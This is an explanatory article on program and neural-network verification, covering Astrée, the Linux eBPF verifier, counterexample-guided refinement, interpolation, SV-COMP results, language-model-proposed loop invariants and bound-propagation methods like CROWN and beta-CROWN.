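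A complete domain is not necessarily useful. A domain whose only description is "any value" is complete for every operation but proves almost nothing. At the other extreme, a domain with a description for every possible set of values loses no information, but it brings back state explosion.

No domain can be precise for all programs and always give an answer, because no algorithm can settle every question about programs. A suitable domain exists for any single safe program, since it could include the program's reachable set as one of its descriptions, but finding that description is the problem the tool was meant to solve.

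Digital filters, which smooth the signals in control software, show why designers add domains for particular kinds of program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives a filter whose new output includes 1.5 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before. If both earlier outputs lie between −*M* and *M*, interval arithmetic bounds the sum of these two terms by 2.2*M*. The bound more than doubles with each new output, so no finite interval is stable. But the two terms partly cancel, and the output stays bounded. A domain of ellipses over pairs of successive outputs can describe this. Astrée, which has a special domain for filters, proves that the output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

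### Astrée and Airbus flight-control software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. It checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero, overflow and out-of-bounds array access. It does not accept programs with dynamic memory allocation or recursive functions, but embedded software generally avoids both, as *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) notes.

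Such a tool must be sound, but it must also raise few false alarms, because engineers have to examine every alarm. The École Normale Supérieure team calculates that a false alarm on 1% of operations would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues began with 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines and refined the analyser until only 11 remained, or 3 on some versions of the program.

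They used octagons, among other domains, but only on small packs of variables, because the program had over 21,000 variables once the analyser counted array elements separately. They reused the results of an earlier analysis to decide which packs to keep, which cut the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes.

In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which is 132,000 lines long, has no run-time errors. According to École Normale Supérieure, the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC, and raised no false alarms. By the end of 2004, a few months before the A380 first flew, Airbus was using Astrée on that aircraft's flight-control code. Monniaux reports in *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* that the tool raised no false alarms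 on two more fly-by-wire programs: one of 70,000 lines, analyzed in an hour, and a more complex one of 380,000 lines, analyzed in ten and a half hours. Astrée's designers eventually removed all false alarms on a family of Airbus programs of up to a million lines.

These results depend on fitting the tool to the code. Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, say that the designers build the analyser for one family of programs, and its users then tune it to each program in the family. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, they add that even a few remaining false alarms must be eliminated for safety and industrial reasons.

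Moving to a different kind of software means repeating much of this work. A successor, AstréeA, analyses concurrent programs and was tested on 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. After four years it could analyse the whole program but still raised many alarms, according to *Ingénierie Numérique et Sécurité*, a project page of the French national research agency (ANR).

Code can also be free of alarms because the analyser never reached it. If every value in a description causes an error, Astrée reports a definite alarm and stops analysing that path, because no values remain to continue with. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (2023) therefore advises developers to fix these alarms first, so that the analyser can reach the code that follows.

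### The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier

eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance, for example. Before such a program runs, the kernel's eBPF verifier must establish that it terminates and accesses only permitted memory. Shachnai and colleagues call this verifier arguably the most widely used abstract interpreter in the world, since it runs on billions of devices. It has to finish while the user waits for the program to load. An attacker may have written the program, so any unsound step is a potential security hole.

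The verifier follows each path through a program separately and describes each register, a 64-bit storage slot, in five domains. Four are intervals, which treat the register as a signed or unsigned number and cover either all 64 bits or only the lower 32. The fifth, tristate numbers, records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x), so 01x0 stands for 4 (0100) or 6 (0110). If the interval for the same register is [2, 6], the verifier can tighten it to [4, 6].

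This exchange of information between domains is called reduction, and the verifier does it only approximately. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example that combines the interval [10, 14] with the tristate number 1x0x, which stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 belong to both, but the verifier narrows the interval only to [10, 13].

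**Proving the operators sound.** The same research group at Rutgers University built Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas. A solver then checks the soundness condition for all possible inputs. In 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs, which unrelated changes to the kernel have since fixed.

Agni also found that six operators, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of "and", "or" and "exclusive or", were unsound on their own. No actual program could exploit this, because every operator ended with a shared reduction step whose output never included the inputs that caused the errors. But a later change to that step could have exposed them. The kernel developers accepted patches that made each operator sound on its own.

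The patches also made the proofs faster. Agni used to check each operator together with the shared step, which took a few hours for older kernels. As developers made the shared step more complex, the time rose to 36 hours, and from version 6.4 the solver failed to finish even after weeks. Once the operators were sound on their own, the researchers could verify them and the shared step separately. This cut the running time to minutes in most cases, according to a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024). Agni is now part of the kernel's automatic testing, and Vishwanathan and colleagues report proofs for the arithmetic, logic and jump operators up to version 7.1-rc1.

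Over the same years, the verifier kept producing intervals whose minimum was larger than their maximum, a fault that the proofs allowed. Suppose a register has the interval [0, 15] and the tristate number 1111, so its value is exactly 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it treated the true branch as possible. It reduced the interval to [0, 10], then used the tristate number to raise the lower bound to 15, which gave [15, 10].

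That result should have been ⊥, but the verifier had no way to represent ⊥. Instead, it reset the register to "any value" and continued along a path that no run can take. The proofs had not ruled this out because the soundness condition concerns only values that can occur. No values can occur on an impossible branch, so the condition holds there whatever the operator returns.

The error was on the safe side, but it could make the verifier reject a good program because of code that never runs, or use up its instruction limit exploring such code. In one case, the verifier rejected valid programs from the networking software Cilium when a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections.

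Vishwanathan and colleagues' remedy checks whether the five descriptions share any value, without listing the values. Its main part is a function that returns the next member of a tristate number above a given value. For example, the tristate number x100 stands for 4 and 12. When the check compares it with the interval [5, 11], it finds that 5 is not a member and that the next member is 12, which is above 11. The interval and x100 therefore share no value, and the verifier can drop the branch. The full check added 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average. The researchers proved the function correct for all inputs, and Linux has adopted it.

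**What remains unproved.** The proofs cover only part of the verifier. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that the verifier as a whole has no formal specification and that its code more than doubled in size in four years. New soundness bugs still appear outside the verified operators. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, described one in the code that handles loads from memory. The verifier combined the new value's range with bounds left over from an earlier instruction, instead of discarding those bounds. It could then treat the register as having one known value while the program loaded another. OSV scores the bug 8.8 out of 10, but Oracle's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) rates its impact as low.

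Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43070* describes another bug, in the labels that link related registers. The verifier kept a register's label after an instruction had reordered that register's bytes, so it could apply facts about one register to another that no longer matched. Red Hat rates the bug moderate because only administrators can load eBPF programs on its systems. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, found that most of the eBPF vulnerabilities they collected arose in the code that supports programs as they run, not in the verifier.

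**Safe programs that the verifier rejects.** None of the five domains can relate one register to another, which leads to false alarms like the one for *x* − *y*. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes up *u* bytes, the second starts at position *u* and may use up to 800 − *u* bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier bounds the position and the length separately by [0, 800], adds them to get [0, 1600], and rejects the program.

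An octagon could record that the two numbers add up to at most 800, but Cai and colleagues consider relational domains too slow and complex to use inside the kernel. Two recent systems leave the difficult reasoning to software outside the kernel. When the five domains fail, the verifier writes a formula stating that the program takes this path and breaks the rule. An outside solver looks for a proof that the formula can never be true, and the kernel only has to check that proof. For the buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes.

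The kernel has to trust the proof checker, though not the solver. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker of one of these systems, and showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula cannot be satisfied. In their tests it accepted every valid proof that the old checker accepted, rejected the forgeries, and ran 1.3 times as fast.

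## Refining an abstraction that is too coarse

Astrée's designers studied its false alarms and added new domains to remove them. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this work. The verifier starts with a coarse abstraction and uses each spurious counterexample it finds to decide which detail to add.

### The refinement loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, set out the method in 2000. It has four steps:

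1. Build an existential abstraction of the system.
2. Search it for a violation. If there is none, the property holds of the system.
3. If there is one, replay it on the concrete system. If a concrete run follows the same path and breaks the rule, report that run.
4. If no concrete run does so, split the block where the replay failed and return to step 2.

To replay a path, the verifier takes the starting states in the path's first block, then all the states in the second block that they can step to, and so on. If the set of states for any block is empty, no concrete run follows the path, so the counterexample is spurious.

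For the counter that adds 2 modulo 1000, the low/high abstraction raises a false alarm because 0 and 7 share the block of numbers below 500. The replay fails immediately, since the only starting state is 0. If the verifier then gives 7 its own block, the next search finds a path from the low block to {7}, because the counter goes from 5 to 7. This replay also fails, because from 0 the counter goes to 2, which is not in {7}.

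In the second failure, the replay reached 0, but the abstract step to {7} comes from 5, so the verifier has to put 0 and 5 in different blocks. Any split that does this removes the alarm, wherever it puts the other 497 numbers in the low block.

Dividing a block poorly adds unnecessary blocks and slows down later searches. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the refinement with the fewest blocks is NP-hard. Their tool keeps the undecided states together with those that cause the false step, which is fast to compute but can create more blocks than necessary. When there are several variables, the tool divides the values of each group of related variables separately, so one division can cut many blocks.

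For a liveness property, the violation may be a path that ends in a loop, which the verifier cannot replay forever. But if a block on the loop contains *n* concrete states, a run that visits the block *n* + 1 times must repeat one of them, and can then repeat that cycle forever. Clarke and colleagues use this fact to limit how many times the loop must be replayed. In the traffic light that merges green and yellow into "go", the concrete light can stay in "go" for two steps but not three, so the abstract path that stays there forever is spurious.

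They tested the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Fujitsu's engineers had simplified the design by hand from 61,500 lines of hardware description to about 10,600, but two leading model checkers still could not verify it. The new tool simplified 144 of the roughly 350 remaining variables, refined its abstraction three times, and found a previously unknown bug.

### 500 splits or one predicate

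Suppose the verifier always splits off the counter states that step directly into the chain of blocks leading to 7. After 5 it splits off 3, then 1, and then 999, because 999 steps to 1. It continues down through the odd numbers in the high block and then those left in the low block, ending with 9. It takes 500 splits before the two large blocks contain only even numbers and the search finds no path to 7. The abstraction then has 502 blocks, while an exhaustive search of the counter would have visited only 500 states.

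Clarke and colleagues' rule does no better here. It splits off 0, then 2, then 4, and so repeats the exhaustive search.

Splitting the numbers into even and odd completes the proof at once. Like the other splits, it removes the false alarm by putting 0 and 5 in different blocks. But we can't tell from this alarm that parity is the better choice, because 0 and 5 also differ in size. The hard part of refinement is choosing a distinction that also rules out later false alarms.

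### Predicate abstraction

Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced predicate abstraction in 1997. A predicate is a formula about the state, such as "*x* is even" or "*x* < 500", and the abstraction records only whether each chosen predicate is true. The low/high abstraction has one predicate. An abstraction with *k* predicates has up to 2ᵏ blocks, and adding a predicate can split every block in two.

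To find the abstract steps, the verifier uses a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. For example, the solver might check whether any even *x* makes *x* + 2, modulo 1000, odd. None does, so the even block has no step to the odd block. Because the solver works on the formula instead of listing the states, the verifier can find abstract steps even when there are infinitely many states.

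One source of new predicates is the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition before a step that guarantees a given condition after it. To guarantee that *x* is not 7 after the counter's next step, *x* must not be 5 before it. To guarantee that, *x* must not be 3 one step earlier. Working backwards like this removes the spurious path. In an example from *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025), for a graph-rewriting system, a single such predicate eliminates the counterexample. On the counter, however, the same method produces the 500 slow splits.

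### Craig interpolation

To use Craig interpolation, the verifier cuts the spurious path at some point and writes one formula, *A*, for the part before the cut and another, *B*, for the part after it, including the violation. No run follows the whole path, so *A* and *B* cannot both be true. An interpolant is a formula that follows from *A*, contradicts *B*, and mentions only the variables that *A* and *B* share, which are the program's variables at the cut. It gives a reason why a run that reaches the cut cannot go on to the violation, and it can leave out how the run got there.

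*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) illustrates this with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. It starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and each round of its loop replaces *a* with *b*, and *b* with the sum of the old *a* and *b*. The property to prove is that the result, *a*, is never negative. Although *a* ≥ 0 is true on every run, it is not enough for a proof by induction, because a round that began with *a* = 0 and *b* = −1 would make *a* negative. When the verifier cuts a two-round path after the first round, one possible interpolant is *b* ≥ 1. If overflow is ignored, the two predicates together complete the proof, because whenever *a* is at least 0 and *b* is at least 1 before a round, both are at least 1 after it.

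A longer path needs an interpolant at each point, and each must guarantee the next. Once the verifier adds them all as predicates, no abstract path of that length leads to the violation, though Rümmer notes that paths of other lengths may remain. For the counter's path from 0 to 7 in one step, a solver might return *x* < 5 before the step and *x* < 7 after it. These rule out that path, but a longer abstract path still goes from the numbers below 5, through the state containing 5 and 6, to 7. "*x* is even" is also a valid interpolant at both points, and it rules out paths of every length. Whether the verifier needs another round therefore depends on which interpolants the solver returns.

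Interpolants can also turn bounded model checking into a full proof. The verifier first checks that no run breaks the rule within *k* steps. It then computes an interpolant after the first step. This interpolant covers every state reachable in one step, and perhaps others, but none that can reach a violation in the next *k* − 1 steps. The verifier adds these states to the starting set and repeats. If the set stops growing, it is an invariant. If the verifier finds a path to a violation from the enlarged set, the path may start from one of the extra states, so the verifier has to try again with a larger *k*.

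### When refinement ends

Refinement always ends on a finite system, because each split divides a block into nonempty parts and there can never be more blocks than states. Clarke and colleagues proved that, given enough time, their method settles any property whose violations are paths or loops. This guarantee can be of little use in practice. If the counter used a full 64-bit register, splitting off the odd numbers one by one would take 2⁶³ splits.

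With infinitely many states, refinement can go on forever. If the counter ranges over all the integers and never wraps around, but still starts at 0 and adds 2, weakest preconditions give 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on forever. The parity predicate still settles the question immediately. No method of choosing predicates can avoid this problem for every program, so a check of a C program may time out, as *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) notes.

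### Device drivers: SLAM and BLAST

Verifying device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware, was an early success for CEGAR. Many rules for drivers concern the order of operations, such as never acquiring a lock that the driver already holds. Proving that a driver follows such a rule often takes only a few predicates.

Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research began the SLAM project, which applied the method to drivers written in C. SLAM translates a driver into a Boolean program, which keeps the original's branches, loops and function calls but has only true/false variables, one for each predicate. It then searches this program for violations, replays any it finds on the C code, and adds predicates if the violation is spurious.

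For example, suppose each round of a driver's loop acquires a lock and copies a packet count into a variable called *old*. If a request is waiting, the driver releases the lock and adds 1 to the count. The loop repeats while the count differs from *old*. An abstraction that records only whether the driver holds the lock raises a false alarm in which the driver acquires the lock, finds no request, repeats the loop and acquires the lock again. In the real program, the loop ends if there was no request, because the count still equals *old*. Adding the predicate "the count equals *old*" completes the proof, whatever the count is.

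Microsoft included SLAM in its Static Driver Verifier, which it gave to other companies that write drivers for Windows.

SLAM built a new Boolean program after every refinement. BLAST, a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, avoided this with lazy abstraction, which its developers introduced in 2002. The verifier builds a graph of abstract states as it searches, and when a violation turns out to be spurious, it refines only the part of the graph that needs more detail. Tools of this kind can also keep separate predicates for each point in the program. In the driver, the predicate about the count matters only inside the loop. Rümmer describes a later algorithm, Impact, that computes new interpolants for each path it examines instead of storing predicates for reuse.

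### What current tools achieve

CPAchecker, developed at LMU Munich, continues this line of work and combines predicate abstraction with many other techniques. It regularly enters the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks on C programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Each task is a program with one property to prove or refute. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

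| Category | Tasks | Highest-scoring tool | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 | 1 | 3 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 | 0 | 0 |
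| All C programs | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |

UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, also works by refinement. It generalises each spurious path into a family of impossible paths and excludes them together. CPAchecker solved more tasks in total, 21,632, with four false alarms and no wrong proofs. It came second because a proof earns two points and a bug only one, and because the overall score weights the categories equally, whatever their size. A wrong proof loses 32 points and a false alarm 16, which discourages guessing.

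Even the best tools left many tasks unsolved. CPAchecker won the reachability category by solving 56% of its tasks. Mopsa won the software systems category, which uses code from real projects such as Linux device drivers and the BusyBox utilities, by solving 44%. Mopsa is an abstract interpreter like Astrée, so refinement is not always the better approach on real code.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of program. CPAchecker scored 927 of 929 possible points on variants from software product lines, but only 327 of 1,951 on programs derived from hardware designs (SV-COMP 2026 results page).

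For many tasks, SV-COMP awards points for an answer only if the tool supplies a witness, such as the invariants behind a proof, and another tool confirms the witness. UAutomizer gave 736 correct answers that no other tool confirmed.

### Invariants proposed by language models

A wrong guess at a loop invariant cannot lead to a wrong proof if a sound verifier checks that the guess is an invariant and that it implies the required property when the loop ends. Language models can therefore supply the guesses without being trusted.

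Early attempts to generate loop invariants with machine learning had moderate success. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that Code2Inv, a system trained by reinforcement learning, solved 92 of 133 small programs, and that LEMUR, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, solved 107. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), language models produced verified invariants in up to 49% of cases when they followed a series of instructions, and in 76% when the prompt included worked examples.

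Later systems give the model more precise feedback. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, prompt the model to explain why its invariant should work, translate the explanation into logical steps, and use a solver to find a step that does not follow. In one example, a counter *j* increases by 1 until it exceeds *m*. The model's explanation relied on *j* then being equal to *m* + 1, but its invariant set no upper bound on *j*. After receiving the faulty step as feedback, the model added the bound *j* ≤ *m* + 1, and the proof succeeded. With GPT-4.1, the system solved 445 of 460 programs, and 47 of 50 that involve non-linear properties.

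Loops that behave differently in different phases are harder, because the invariant has to combine several cases. In *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the language model propose a separate piece of the invariant for each combination of branch conditions. If the solver finds a counterexample, their tool, CLOVER, works out which combination it belongs to and has the model repair only that piece. CLOVER solved 35 of 54 such programs, while the best other tool that uses a language model solved 29 and the best conventional tool solved 22. On more standard programs, CLOVER solved 355 of 366.

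These methods do not need a commercial model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) ran freely available models on a single machine, so companies could use the system without sending their source code elsewhere. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431 of 499 problems, with the verifier ESBMC checking every proposal. A search without any language model had already solved 75 of these. Giving the model the facts proved by that search and recombining the sound parts of its failed proposals helped weaker models most, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 307 solved problems to 342.

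Existing verifiers can often solve the same problems without a language model, so a high success rate does not by itself show that the model improves on them. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model improves on the verifier UAutomizer, using 866 programs from SV-COMP. The system runs two checks at the same time. One tries to prove the invariant the model proposes, and the other assumes that invariant and tries to prove the required property. If both succeed, the property is proved. If the second finds a violation, the violation is real even if the invariant is false, because assuming the invariant can exclude runs of the program but cannot add any.

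In one of their examples, a program must never reach *x* = 700. The invariant *x* > 0 is true but does not rule out 700. As with the counter, an invariant about remainders proves the property, because *x* always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 700 leaves remainder 0.

GPT-5.2 proposed one invariant for each program, and the verifier confirmed 710 of them. These helped solve 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone within 60 seconds, but only one that it could not solve alone within 500 seconds. Choosing the best of eight proposals raised these numbers to 25 and 3. UAutomizer could not solve any of a separate set of problems within ten minutes, but the system solved 24 of them.

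Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Only 7 of the proposed invariants were wrong, but 19 repeated the property to be proved and 9 were trivial facts such as simple bounds. More capable models have appeared since these experiments. The programs were short, averaging 52 lines in this test and 18 to 25 in four earlier collections. The Airbus program that Astrée verified had 132,000 lines.

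## Bounding what a neural network can output

A feedforward network has no loops, so a verifier does not have to search for an invariant. It can start from a set of inputs, compute the effect of each layer in turn, and end with a set that contains every possible output for those inputs. Most of the precision lost along the way is lost at the ReLUs, and little at the weighted sums.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early method of this kind in 2010. They replaced the network's smooth S-shaped activation function with a coarser approximation, and refined the approximation whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious. Katz and colleagues note that the method handled at most 20 hidden neurons. AI2, a 2018 system by Gehr and colleagues, applied abstract interpretation to much larger networks. According to Zhang and Wiklicky's *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural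 Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), AI2 defines sound operations for fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers, the usual parts of an image classifier.

The requirement for such a classifier is usually local robustness. Given an image and a small number ε, the classifier must assign the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. The verifier subtracts the score of each wrong class from the score of the right one and has to prove that every difference is positive for all these images.

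A small network is enough to compare the methods. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The true maximum of *y* is 2. If both neurons are on, *y* = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, *y* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ or *x*₁ − *x*₂, and neither can exceed 2. The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.5.

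### Intervals and zonotopes

Each neuron's ReLU takes an input *z* with range [*l*, *u*]. Interval analysis bounds the ReLU's output by replacing any negative endpoint with zero. Here *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ both range over [−2, 2], so *h*₁ and *h*₂ range over [0, 2] and *y* over [0, 4]. The bound of 4 is too high because *h*₁ is 2 only when *x*₂ = 1 and *h*₂ is 2 only when *x*₂ = −1, but intervals do not track this shared dependence on *x*₂.

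To do better, a verifier has to relate each neuron's output to its input. This is easy if *l* is at least 0, because the neuron is always on and *h* = *z*, or if *u* is at most 0, because it is always off and *h* = 0. A neuron with *l* below 0 and *u* above 0 is unstable, and its graph has a bend. The straight line from one end of the graph to the other lies on or above the graph, so

*h* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

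With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, this upper line is *z*/2 + 1. At *z* = 0 it allows *h* to be 1, although the true value is 0.

A zonotope describes a set of points by a centre and a list of directions, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. A weighted sum turns one zonotope into another with no loss of precision. A coordinate's highest value is its value at the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the directions.

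For an unstable neuron, the usual zonotope rule adds a lower line parallel to the upper one and passing through zero. The neuron's output then lies in a band, which the verifier writes as

*h* = λ*z* + μ + με, where λ = *u*/(*u* − *l*) and μ = −*ul*/(2(*u* − *l*)).

The new factor ε, between −1 and 1, stands for the unknown position within the band. (It is unrelated to the ε that limits changes to an image.) In the example, λ and μ are both ½. If the inputs are *x*₁ = ε₁ and *x*₂ = ε₂, then

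*h*₁ = ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₃,

*h*₂ = ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₄,

*y* = ε₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

The two ε₂ terms cancel, and *y* lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower bound is worse than the interval method's 0.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network with inputs between 0 and 1. The first neuron is then always on, so only the second needs a new direction. In general, the zonotope gains one direction for every unstable neuron.

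### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN keep the upper line but allow a different slope for the lower one: *h* ≥ α*z*, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines give

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in *x*₂ cancel again. With a lower slope of 0 for both neurons, *y* is at least 0, so the range is [0, 3].

In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with a line in terms of that neuron's inputs, collects the terms, and repeats this for the layer before. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for one with a negative coefficient. When only the network's inputs remain, the formula's extreme value is easy to compute. The verifier needs *l* and *u* for every hidden neuron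 to draw the lines, and it can find them by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn.

DeepPoly sets α to 1 if *u* is larger than −*l* and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which also adapts the slope to each neuron. It handles other activation functions too, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, by computing lines above and below the curve. CROWN could bound the output of a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

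### Star sets

A star set also has a centre and a list of directions, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the factors, not only separate limits of −1 and 1. A weighted sum changes the centre and directions but not the inequalities. *NNV* (2020), which describes the verification tool of that name, notes that star sets therefore take less computation to transform than general polyhedra.

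The exact ReLU rule splits a star in two. One part adds the inequality *z* ≥ 0 and keeps the neuron's value, and the other adds *z* ≤ 0 and sets the value to zero. In the example, this produces four stars, one for each on/off pattern. The maximum of *y* is 2 in three of them and 0 in the one where both neurons are off, so the exact maximum is 2. The number of stars can double with every unstable neuron.

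The approximate rule keeps a single star. It adds a new factor for the neuron's output and three inequalities: *h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, and the upper line. These enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the neuron's graph. A linear program then finds the largest output. In the example, the triangles still allow *y* = 3, at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 with both neurons at 1.5.

| Method | Rule for an unstable neuron | Range for *y* |
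|---|---|---|
| Intervals | from 0 to *u* | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | a band between parallel lines | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds | upper line, and a lower line of slope 0 here | [0, 3] |
| Approximate star | triangle | [0, 3] |
| Exact star | two separate cases | [0, 2] |

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, on the ACAS Xu networks, exact star analysis was on average almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex, and the approximate version about 118 times as fast. For larger networks, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a relaxed star method that loosens the approximation further to reduce computation.

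### Splitting into cases

No method that keeps a single set proves that *y* is at most 2.5. Branch and bound proves this bound by splitting the problem where the bound is too loose. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. In each case the neuron is linear, so it no longer needs its triangle. If the bound for a case is still too weak, the verifier splits that case again.

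For the small network, it can begin with the first neuron:

- If *z*₁ ≤ 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *h*₂, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If *z*₁ ≥ 0, then *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The upper line for *h*₂ gives *y* ≤ 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1. The verifier therefore splits this case on the second neuron.
  - If *z*₂ ≥ 0, then *y* = 2*x*₁ ≤ 2.
  - If *z*₂ ≤ 0, then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 2.

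The proof needs three final cases, one fewer than the four on/off patterns. A large network can need far fewer cases than it has patterns, because one good bound can prove the property for every pattern in which a few neurons have the same states. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. This works well for a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, because the lines that bound each neuron's output fit more closely over smaller input ranges. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so its verifier usually splits neurons instead.

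### Tightening the bound for each case

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs, but if they take longer to compute, it checks fewer cases per second. Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case. Most of the progress since then has come from computing bounds of similar quality with simple matrix operations, which graphics processors (GPUs) can perform for thousands of cases at once.

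**Optimised slopes.** Every lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier is free to look for the best one. Suppose the requirement is that *y* is at least *x*₁, which is true of the small network. Using slopes α₁ and α₂ for the lower lines gives

*y* − *x*₁ ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)*x*₁ + (α₁ − α₂)*x*₂.

If each slope has to be 0 or 1, as in DeepPoly, the right side can fall to −1 with any combination. If both slopes are ½, the right side is 0 and the proof is complete.

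Alpha-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no gradient steps. Every intermediate choice of slopes gives sound bounds, so the verifier can stop at any time. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used this procedure to speed up branch and bound.

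**Split constraints.** CROWN on its own does not restrict the inputs to those consistent with a split. When the first neuron is on and the second is off, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. CROWN minimises this over the whole input square and gets −2, at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = −1. But that input turns the first neuron off, so it does not belong to this case.

Beta-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the constraint to the formula with a multiplier. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0 in this case, subtracting a positive multiple of it can only lower the result. For every β ≥ 0, therefore,

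*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − β(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

With β = 1 the right side is 0 for every input in the square, so the bound rises from −2 to the exact value, 0. Gradient steps can adjust β along with the slopes. Wang and colleagues proved that the best choice of β and the slopes gives the same bound as the linear program if the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed. Beta-CROWN can get a better bound than the linear program by tightening those ranges too.

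The multipliers also make the search complete. Some combinations of splits match no input, and CROWN cannot always detect them. With beta-CROWN, the bound for such a combination can rise without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can discard it.

One benchmark has 100 properties for a small classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A verifier based on linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds per property and ran out of time on 36% of them. Beta-CROWN, with a better rule for choosing splits, averaged 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%, while examining about 200 times as many cases.

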